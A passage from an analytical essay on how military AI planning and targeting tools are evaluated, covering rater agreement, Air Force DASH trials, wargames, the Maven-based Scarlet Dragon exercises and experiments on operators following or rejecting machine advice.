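κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of plans on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them approves a plan. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two officers each judge the same 100 plans:

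| | Officer B: viable | Officer B: not viable |
|---|---|---|
| Officer A: viable | 45 | 15 |
| Officer A: not viable | 5 | 35 |

Officers A and B agree on 80 of the 100 plans, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Officer A approves 60 percent of the plans and officer B approves 50 percent. By chance they would both approve 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent, and both reject 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, so *p*ₑ is 0.50. Kappa is then 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6.

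Kappa can be low even when the judges nearly always agree. Suppose each officer rejects five plans in 100, but never the same five. They agree on 90 plans, while chance alone would give 90.5, so kappa is about −0.05. They have no common view of which plans are bad, and finding the bad plans was the purpose of the rating. (For a five-point scale, testers use a weighted version of kappa that treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.)

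A high kappa shows that the judges apply the same standard, but the standard can be wrong. If every officer on a panel learned to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars before sending in bombers, they will all approve a plan that begins this way. The plan will fail if the enemy has put out decoy radars and hidden the real ones. More judges from the same staff college would not help. A judge from another service or country might, and so might one whose job is to play the enemy and look for a way to beat the plan.

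Language models can make this problem worse. A model trained on an army's manuals will tend to write plans that sound like them, and officers who learned from the same manuals will tend to like those plans. The panel may then be rating how familiar a plan is.

### Three pilots and a tactics manual

Even a very small panel can locate a fault. Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, asked three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots to assess a program that answers questions about tactics. The program splits a manual into overlapping passages of 1,200 characters and retrieves the five that best match the question, which a language model then uses to write an answer. The pilots, who averaged 933 flight hours, rated answers to five questions from each of three language models on a scale from 1 (very inadequate) to 5 (very adequate).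 The Fighting Wing, Double Attack and Loose Deuce in the table are ways for two fighters to work together.

| Question | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advantage of flying as a pair | 4.67 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| Advantages of the Fighting Wing for new pilots | 4.67 | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| Weaknesses of the Fighting Wing | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| What was new in the Double Attack | 3.33 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
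| Loose Deuce compared with Double Attack | 5.00 | 4.67 | 5.00 |

Every pilot gave every model a 3 for its answer on the weaknesses of the Fighting Wing. Three different models are unlikely to write equally middling answers independently, but they all worked from the same retrieved passages, so Dantas suspects the retrieval step. The pilots also rated the relevance of the retrieved text lower (3.67) than the clarity of the answers (4.33), which fits this explanation. A plausible cause is the program's limit of 4,000 characters on the text it passes to the model. Only about three of the five passages reach the model whole, and the weaknesses may have been in one that the program cut. Raising the limit and having the pilots rate the new answers would test this.

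Kappa can't show whether the nine identical ratings reflect real agreement. If everyone always gives a 3, chance agreement is also 100 percent and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The pilots may all have judged the answers half right, or they may have picked the middle of the scale because they weren't sure. Dantas considers the panel too small to analyse agreement or rank the models, so Mistral's lead over Qwen, 4.40 to 4.00, is weak evidence that it performs better.

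The questions came from one chapter of a book published in 1985, and a pilot could look up the weaknesses it lists. This makes the answers easier to judge than a plan. The ratings provide no evidence on whether the book's advice would work against a modern opponent.

### Decisions on which experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree because they have different priorities, but kappa counts this as measurement error. In the Moment, a programme the Pentagon's research agency DARPA announced in 2022, starts from such disagreements. Its test problem is medical triage, where a medic has more casualties than they can treat. Matt Turek, who ran the programme, argued that ordinary AI testing requires people to agree on the right outcome, and that in hard triage cases they don't.

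The programme's researchers instead try to measure what a decision-maker gives weight to, adjust an algorithm to match, and ask whether experts would be willing to hand the decision to it. As part of this work, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) labelled 62 triage scenarios with six attributes that a decision-maker might weigh, including fairness and moral desert (whether a casualty's own conduct should affect who gets treatment first). Their paper, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, showed that written instructions could move a language model's choices towards a given attribute.

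Testers can use this design to check whether a model decides as a chosen person would, but not whether the casualties survive. An officer may also be glad to delegate to a model that shares his bias, so willingness to delegate is weak evidence of the model's quality.

The approach would suit only some targeting questions. Two commanders can lawfully differ on how much risk to their own soldiers they will accept to spare a bridge. But whether people are sleeping in the building next to the bridge is a question of fact, and a panel that disagrees about it needs better information. Testers should therefore separate questions of judgment from questions of fact before asking for ratings.

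### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has publicised direct comparisons between military planners and software. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software teams spend up to two weeks in Las Vegas building planning tools, and military crews work through simulated battles with and without the tools. A larger version in May 2026, MASH, combined three kinds of tool.

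| Trial | Task | Speed reported | Quality reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Suggesting actions | 7 times faster | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 16 or 400 times faster | Errors on par with people's; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Writing courses of action | Up to 90% faster | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No share of viable plans |
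| DASH, July 2026 | Problems with "no perfect answer" | No figure | No share of viable plans |

Some of the speed gain may come from practice. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, a mixed American and Canadian staff in the first trial worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so they knew the kind of problem by the second run. The MASH figure has the same weakness, because it comes from a captain, quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, who compared his team's current pace with its pace "a week ago". Testers could separate the effect of the software from that of practice by having half the crews start with the tools and half without.

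The two speedups reported for DASH 2 come from different officers' figures. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, said that recommendations came 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds and the staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated the 400-fold difference from Claude's figures. That ratio compares plans produced per second and excludes the time a commander needs to read them.

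Claude also said that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and he blamed the two-week deadline. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the officers taking part, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message. Finding a wrong sensor takes an officer much longer than the few seconds needed to reject an absurd plan, because the officer has to know the sensors and check each one.

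The number of plans makes this checking harder. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. For one of the tools, 70 percent of the solutions were valid, which leaves an average of about 90 invalid solutions per problem. Because the tools rank their solutions, the share of valid ones among the first three or four would be more useful than the overall share. Ohlund said that one correction would have raised that tool's figure from 70 to more than 90 percent, but this is a forecast, not a test result.

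DASH 3 produced the most striking comparison. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97 percent of the time, against 48 percent for people, who took about 19 minutes. Chance probably doesn't explain a gap this wide, because a share that rounds to 97 percent requires at least 29 plans and one that rounds to 48 percent at least 21. But plans by one crew are not independent, because a single misread table could have spoiled many of them.

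The test conditions explain more of the software's advantage. Ohlund described them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately stressed the crews and gave them an hour for problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone used unclassified stand-ins for the real data, after reading about 20 pages of briefing, all of which the software retained. Before the test, the company with the best tool had also cleaned the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts so that its program could use them.

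The software therefore reached 97 percent with prepared data, while the people who reached 48 percent were tired and working from raw data. Giving both sides the cleaned tables would show how much of the difference came from the planning itself. The 97 percent is also the best result of seven teams, so luck may have raised it. Ohlund said that no tool was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

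Weather was largely missing from the test. Because the simulation was limited, organisers introduced weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. In this later trial, the tools therefore had less chance to repeat an error Claude cited from DASH 2, choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That is compatible with 97 percent viability, since a workable plan can still need improvement.

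Henley does not name the people who judged the plans in DASH 3 or explain what made a plan viable, so nobody can calculate a kappa or tell whether the judging was blind. In MASH, the operators served as "expert evaluators" while the developers sat directly behind them and changed the tools in response. This is a sensible way to improve software but a poor way to score it, because the judges helped to shape what they were judging.

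The scenarios for July 2026 came from inside too. Veterans of the host squadron wrote them, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The same squadron had entered its own software team in earlier trials. Nothing suggests that it favoured anyone, but people write the problems they can imagine, and tools that developers tune for two weeks beside the writers' colleagues will tend to be good at those problems. An outside team could write a few scenarios and keep them sealed until the final day.

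Fewer quality figures have been published since 2025. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis of the MASH data was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions. Validity would be worth measuring in a chain of three tools, because the last tool builds on any mistakes the first two make.

### Wargames against people and programs

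A wargame tests a plan further than a panel does because an opponent responds to the plan. The opponent can be a person, a language model or a simple program, and this choice heavily affects the result.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with language models simulating such teams. Both played the same wargame, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in separate runs. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but individual actions differed significantly, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices also depended on whether they decided directly or first simulated a discussion among the players. The simulated discussions were poor, with the players agreeing too readily.

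Models have changed a great deal since then, so the size of these differences is out of date. The differences remain hard to interpret because nobody knows how the fictional crisis would have ended. Where a model's choices differ from the experts', the model could be wrong, or its choices could reflect something the experts missed. The comparison can still show that a model is a bad stand-in for human players, which is useful to know if someone plans to use it as one.

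Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that the Air Force intends to use the same AI tools for its own side and for the enemy. Eliahu Niewood, who heads the department's studies and analysis, admitted that the fog of war, meaning the confusion and missing information of real combat, "is not something we really know how to incorporate". He hopes that AI personas of commanders will help. Lamparth and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because their results did not differ significantly when they told their models to play characters as different as a pacifist and an aggressive sociopath. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but the Air Force would need to test this before relying on them.

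Using the same tools for both sides creates a further risk. If the planning tool leaves out feints, an enemy simulated with it won't use them, and the plan will win the game because it was never tested against them. Niewood recognises that opponents "may think differently than we do" and says the Air Force is working with intelligence agencies on the problem. China has fought no major regional war recently, so they have few real Chinese decisions to compare with the simulated ones.

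Simple programs make cheaper opponents. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, describe COA-Bench, a set of 50 synthetic planning cases in which a formula does the judging. There are five types of mission, from evacuating civilians to attacking air defences, with ten versions of each. A plan's basic score is

*q* = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk.

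A separate checklist, based loosely on an Army field manual, gives credit for features such as clear objectives, supply and risk reduction. The friendly side won 46 of the 50 cases when the simulated enemy took a single random response, and 41 when the enemy could choose the best of eight. The friendly side's average advantage kept shrinking as the enemy considered more responses, up to 16. A wargame win rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also report how thoroughly the opponent searched for a good response.

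In another version, five programs proposed plans, others criticized them, and the two best plans received extra actions to address the criticism. The scoring system then chose a revised plan in 76 percent of cases. Vidra and colleagues take this as a sign that the revision was more than cosmetic, but that is doubtful. The checklist rewards actions that reduce risk, and the revision adds such actions, so the score could rise without the plan getting better. The measured pressure from the enemy also hardly changed.

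Vidra and colleagues warn that their scoring method may favor plans that experts would reject, and that 50 cases built from templates can't represent real planning. The planners they tested choose options largely at random, so the results don't show how language models would perform. They also report a fault in the benchmark. One setting was supposed to change how each scenario presented the situation, but the program only stored it as a label. A test of how sensitive plans were to this setting therefore returned a difference of exactly zero, which a careless reader could have mistaken for robustness. After the repair, the difference was 0.066. Testers of any planning tool can guard against this by making a change that should affect the score and checking that it does.

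### Scarlet Dragon and the cell of 2,000

In live exercises, a model's output can again be checked against a known truth. In the US Army's Scarlet Dragon series, which the XVIII Airborne Corps began in 2020, soldiers use the Maven Smart System to practise the targeting cycle, from finding a target to firing at it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the exercises begin with simple simulations and end with live rounds fired at practice targets. In October 2021 the corps searched an area across four eastern states for specific simulated targets (C4ISRNET, *Army’s Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets*, 2021).

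Such a search can measure both kinds of error. The organisers know where they put each target, so they can count the misses. If they use a mock-up of something that exists nowhere else in the area, they can also count any flag elsewhere as a false alarm. Such counts are hardly possible in a war. The TNO team's comparison of a simulator with a logged Dutch exercise relied on the same advantage.

But exercises have few targets. If organisers place five and the system finds all five, a miss rate of up to 45 percent is still possible, by the formula for clean runs. The searchers also know there are targets to find, and the mock enemy isn't hiding to stay alive. More recent events have added other kinds of test. In August 2026, soldiers flew drones over a range at Fayetteville, North Carolina, to see how well individual sensors could detect and track them (Hocson, 2026, *XVIII Airborne Corps tests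 counter-UAS tech with industry partners*). Testing each sensor separately makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause.

The claim that 20 people with Maven matched a targeting cell of 2,000 also comes from Scarlet Dragon. Probasco writes that the corps showed it could match the "performance" of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell, while the one in Iraq "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Probasco does not define performance or give an error rate for either group. The study draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on observation of one development exercise in June 2023. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeated the claim in 2026, writing that 20 people in 2022 did work that had required 2,000.

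The two numbers may not be comparable. The 20 are the members of the cell, while the 2,000 appear to include staff who supported the cell in Iraq. The corps also had support: satellite imagery from another agency, engineers from the software companies working beside the soldiers, and at least 21 companies building the system. A fair comparison would include supporting staff in both numbers or in neither.

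The tasks also differed: the 2003 cell worked in a real war, against an enemy who moved and hid, and its mistakes killed people, while the corps showed its pace in exercises. Some of the reduction in staff must also come from digitizing manual work. Before Maven, Army fire-support staff had no easy access to satellite images, and they collected data, asked for permission and matched munitions by hand. Software that only moved requests along faster would reduce the number of people needed, even if its image recognition were useless.

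Probasco reports that soldiers switched off image-recognition algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped, and that they once worked with the developers after changes in the weather had made an algorithm worse. This favours live exercises, because people who had to act on the output spotted faults and could get them fixed. It also means that the result of 20 people matching 2,000 reflects the soldiers and the software together, so it can't be used as a measure of the model's accuracy.

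The one public comparison of accuracy for this unit supports the same conclusion. Humans scored well above the software, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the 2024 Bloomberg report on Maven, attributes the human score to analysts of the XVIII Airborne Corps. If that is correct, the small cell's accuracy depended on its people having time to check what the software found. The corps' leaders want a thousand "high-quality" decisions an hour. At that rate, 20 people deciding separately would each have 72 seconds to accept or dismiss a target.

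## How often operators follow wrong advice

When targeting software makes a mistake, the person reviewing its output can go wrong in two ways. If the software marks a fuel tanker as a launcher, the operator may follow the wrong advice and approve the mark, which psychologists call an error of commission. If it leaves a real launcher unmarked, the operator may never look there and so miss it, which is an error of omission. The invented detector in the first section raised 198 false alarms and missed 10 launchers, so its operator had 198 chances to make an error of commission and 10 to make an error of omission.

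Operators can also reject correct advice, and both kinds of mistake have killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles that killed three people in 2003. An automated aid made an error, and the crews did not correct it because their practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the opposite case of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overrode it.

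Following wrong advice is not always a sign of automation bias, because even a sensible operator will sometimes do it. Suppose there are two possible answers, the operator alone is right with probability *a*, the machine is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the machine is right is

*b*(1 − *a*) / [*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)].

If the operator is right 70 percent of the time and the machine 90 percent, the machine is right in 79 percent of their disagreements. The operator should therefore follow the machine whenever they disagree, although doing so will be a mistake in about one disagreement in five. If the machine is right only half the time, it is right in 30 percent of the disagreements, and the operator should always keep to their own judgment.

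Three research groups have run experiments in which they knew the right answer. In all three, the machine's advice was right about half the time, and nobody told the participants this.

### Random advice in a simulated drone mission

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest rates of yielding to advice. The study tested 135 people in a university laboratory and 423 online, none chosen for military experience. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

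The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their answers 58.3 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. Accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent online.

The laboratory figures imply that people gave up about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. They could therefore still tell the two apart to some extent, but not well enough to make switching pay. (The online figures don't fit together well enough for the same calculation.)

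Participants who changed their answers had initially rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. When the robot agreed with a participant, confidence rose by about 16 points, although the agreement was no evidence that the answer was right. Participants could therefore become more confident in a wrong answer, an effect that would not show up in a count of changed answers.

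The robot's humanlike appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9 percent of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed with them, and 65.1 percent when the disagreement came from a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. This makes the result more relevant to targeting software, which usually has no humanlike form.

Participants rated the robots' ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Switching to the robots' answers would have been sensible if the robots had been better at the task, but they weren't, and participants got no feedback that could have shown them this. Operators in a war may also lack feedback, since investigators often can't establish who was at the site of a strike.

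Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. They also had no human adviser for comparison, so the participants may have been guessing and willing to defer to anyone.

### West Point cadets and civilians

The West Point experiment included human advisers. It grew out of Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, conducted before most people had used a chatbot. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to come closest to the right level of trust. The results broadly followed this pattern, but few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly, according to the later paper.

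In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice trials with feedback, they did ten trials with time limits of 10 or 7 seconds.

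After each first answer, most participants received advice from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and could keep or change their answer. On-screen text described the adviser as either having undergone extensive testing and training or still undergoing it. In some trials no advice came, and the first answer stood.

The main result covers the five easier trials, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent range 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3), after adjustment for background, practice scores, age and sex.

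Both rates probably understate how often wrong advice led people to abandon a right answer, because they include trials in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. In the practice trials, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in later trials were equally accurate, cadets gave up about 11 percent of their right answers and civilians about 35 percent. These figures are rough because the practice trials had no time limit.

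The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than chance with two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect skill at recognising aircraft rather than better judgement about AI. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five trials give only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality and were surveyed three years apart. Kahn and colleagues think military training explains the cadets' advantage, which is plausible, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it.

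Cadets changed their answers about as often when the advice came from the AI (6.5 percent of the time) as when it came from the human analyst (6.1 percent). The description of the adviser's testing mattered more, with cadets changing their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. The ratio between these two rates is safer to use than the rates themselves, because a summary table in the same paper gives an overall rate of 14 percent for cadets. Neither the type of adviser nor the description of its testing affected how often the young civilians changed their answers.

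In this experiment, the adviser's accuracy did not depend on how it was described, so cadets who heeded the description gained nothing, although Kahn and colleagues see their response as a sign of well-judged trust. Heeding such a description would help an officer only if "well tested" meant tested in the conditions the officer faces. The Air Force's missile detector, which had 90 percent confidence but was right 25 percent of the time after a change of sensor and angle, might well have been given the same description.

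### The 44 percent "aversion" figure

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but the denominators don't support this conclusion.

The cadets' percentage is 229 out of 516 trials. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials. The 516 must therefore be nearly all the easier trials with AI advice, whether right or wrong. About half, or 258, had correct advice, and the rest had wrong advice. This split fits the study's count of 20 cases in which cadets followed wrong advice, since 20 out of 258 is 7.8 percent, close to the adjusted 8.3 percent.

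Most of the 229 cases among these 258 trials must be ones in which the cadet was right, the AI gave the same answer and the cadet kept it. Correct advice contradicts a cadet only when the cadet's first answer was wrong, which would have happened about 60 times at the cadets' practice accuracy. The 229 cases therefore don't show that cadets refused correct advice 89 percent of the time.

By the same count, cadets changed to the right answer about 29 times. If they had about 60 chances to do so, they rejected correct advice roughly half the time. If their first answers were right 85 percent of the time, they had only about 39 chances and rejected correct advice about a quarter of the time. The true rate of rejecting correct advice could therefore be much lower than 44 percent or somewhat higher. Comparing it with the rate of automation bias would require counting only the trials in which the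 AI and the participant disagreed.

Even a correct count would not show why people kept their answers. Kahn and colleagues say their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

### Labels on Australian shooting scenes

In an experiment published by the Australian Army's research centre, the machine's advice seemed to have no effect. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues filmed actors in 24 short scenes and showed 12 of these to each of 81 officer cadets (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). They had earlier run a pilot study, after which they called for tighter control of other influences.

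The cadets played a gunner covering a patrol, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each clip, about 20 seconds long, a stranger appeared and eventually produced a weapon, a camera or a phone. A third of the clips had correct labels like those recognition software draws on a screen, a third had wrong labels and a third had none. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage. The labels did not affect their decisions, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for a second group of 27.

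| Labels | Right decisions, clear footage | Right decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a journal article on the same experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to give the labels little weight. They add that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

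The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Even if every decision is treated as independent, the margin of error for the difference between two kinds of label is about 8 percentage points with clear footage and 12 with blurred footage. The experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one at West Point.

Ignoring the labels was also reasonable, because half of them were wrong. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. This is aversion in the everyday sense, but not in the sense of rejecting advice accurate enough to rely on.

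The cadets' own visual judgment was less reliable than the researchers suggest. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that cadets hesitated to fire, because they were right 96.1 percent of the time when they should have held fire but 68.9 percent when they should have shot. Their statistical model shows the opposite pattern. For clear clips with wrong labels and a stranger in military clothing, the estimated chance of a right decision was 94 percent when the stranger had a rifle and 32 percent when he had a camera.

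The figures are consistent if 68.9 percent is the share of shots that were justified and 96.1 percent is the share of decisions to hold fire that were right. On that reading, and if half the clips showed a threat, cadets shot about 42 percent of the harmless people in the clear clips and 53 percent in the blurred ones. One oddly shaped camera led to many of these shots. Correct labels could have prevented many of them, but cadets who had learned to distrust the labels did not use them.

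The cadets' accounts did not match their behaviour. In 45 percent of their answers about wrong labels on blurred clips, they described a negative effect on their decision, yet their decisions were no worse than without labels. Asking operators whether software influenced them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its influence.

### Strike approvals and other choices without a right answer

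*Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), the largest experiment on military personnel, tested 2,015 Israeli personnel on a close replica of a targeting interface in real use. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm.

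Shereshevsky writes that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. The study's abstract, which appears in full in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), makes the weaker claim that explanations reduced the aversion.

The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but they measured how often officers approved strikes, not whether those decisions were correct. Suppose officers approve 90 of 100 proposed strikes when an analyst proposes them and 80 of the same 100 when software does. This gap doesn't show whether they trust the software too much or too little. If 60 of the strikes are justified, they approve at least 20 unjustified ones from the software. If 95 are justified, they reject at least 15 justified ones.

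Explanations that make officers approve more of the software's proposals help when the proposals are right but cause commission errors when they are wrong. An experiment could separate these two effects by including proposals that the researchers know are wrong.

An officer approving a strike must also judge both whether the software has identified the target correctly and whether the expected civilian deaths are acceptable. The officer may trust the software's identification and still want a human colleague to have considered the civilian deaths. That would explain why the gap grew with civilian harm, even if officers do not doubt the software's ability to identify targets.

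Within these limits, the study is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers defer to a machine more readily than to a colleague. Shereshevsky notes that legal scholars often make this assumption without testing it, and warns that his result comes from a single study.

Advice can also change a decision that has no right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser in command-and-control exercises for three months. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, all of them civilian.

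After this advice, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. When the adviser then recommended sparing civilians instead, 28 of these 30 cadets changed again. The experiment had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from having a second chance to think. The results show that the advice influenced the cadets, not that they chose wrongly, and the robot influenced them about as much as the human did.

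Several cadets with a robot had written that they distrusted it, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Stated trust may therefore be a weak guide to behavior. The same caution applies to *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), which surveyed officers at two American war colleges in October 2023. The officers expressed more trust in AI that had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. The survey did not test whether they would spot a wrong recommendation from such a system.

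### What the machine did not flag

None of these experiments measured errors of omission. At West Point, participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers, and Kahn and colleagues list this as a limitation. The Australian clips without labels didn't test for these errors either, because each showed one obvious stranger and the cadets didn't have to search for anything.

A suitable experiment would have one group of analysts search pictures with the software and another group search the same pictures without it. Suppose the pictures contain 100 launchers and the software marks 90. Analysts without the software might find 7 of the 10 it misses. If analysts with the software find only 2 of those 10, the marks have drawn their attention away from 5 launchers they would otherwise have seen. Testers need the group without the software because some launchers are so well hidden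 that nobody would have found them.

Such errors are also harder to notice outside the laboratory. A targeting system can log each recommendation that an operator accepts or rejects, and someone can review a sample later, but the log has no entry for an object that both the software and the operator missed.

In estimates of civilian harm, errors of omission can be the more dangerous kind. An officer may wrongly take an empty result to mean that nobody is near the target, and a strike may follow. The published experiments provide no estimate of how often this would happen.

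### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things, so their percentages can't be averaged.

| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | Only from memory | Reversed 58 to 67% of answers when the robot disagreed |
| Kahn and colleagues | 702 civilians | Yes, against a guide | Followed 18% of wrong AI advice |
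| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Yes, against a guide | Followed 8% of wrong AI advice |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 cadets | Yes, by watching the clip | No measurable effect of labels |
| Shereshevsky | 2,015 military personnel | More easily with added detail | Approved fewer strikes on software's advice than on an analyst's |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | No right answer | About 48% changed their choice after advice |

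In the experiments with a right answer, people deferred to the advice most when they were least able to check it. The drone participants had only a fading memory of a picture, while the cadets could look at the aircraft or the stranger themselves. Within the drone experiment, the least confident participants also switched most, which fits this pattern. An analyst looking at a yellow box on an image is closer to the cadets, while a commander who receives a finished option built from several earlier findings is closer to the drone participants.

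Participants' skill and interest in the task also affect how often they follow wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. This is a reason to give more weight to results from military participants, but most of those participants were cadets rather than experienced analysts, and recognising aircraft for a survey differs from doing an analyst's job.

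Practice with a system that is usually right probably has the opposite effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Each correct answer gives operators more reason to skip the next check. The Australian cadets, by contrast, soon found a mistake in the labels.

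Rare errors are hard to study in experiments. If a system is wrong once in 50 times, a participant who does ten trials has only about one chance in five of seeing an error. The main West Point comparison uses 870 trials with wrong advice, and collecting that many at this error rate would take 43,500 trials. Researchers save effort by making the advice wrong half the time, but then participants who can spot the errors learn to be suspicious. The published rates may therefore understate how often operators follow wrong advice after working for months with a good system.

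The experiments also differed from a busy targeting cell in time pressure and workload. Earlier research cited by Horowitz and Kahn suggests that time pressure makes automation bias more likely. The West Point trials had short time limits, but some Australian cadets felt no urgency, and participants in the drone experiment had no time limit. Nobody had to work through hundreds of targets in a shift, or approve one in about 20 seconds, as journalists have reported from Gaza.

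Finally, no mistake in these experiments hurt anyone. The West Point cadets earned 0.1 percent of their course points for finishing the survey, however well they did. The drone participants saw a reminder that errors could kill children, and they were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy on the robot's advice than from enemy to civilian. The Israeli personnel were also most wary of software when many civilians were at risk. Both results suggest that people grow more careful as the apparent harm from a wrongful strike rises.

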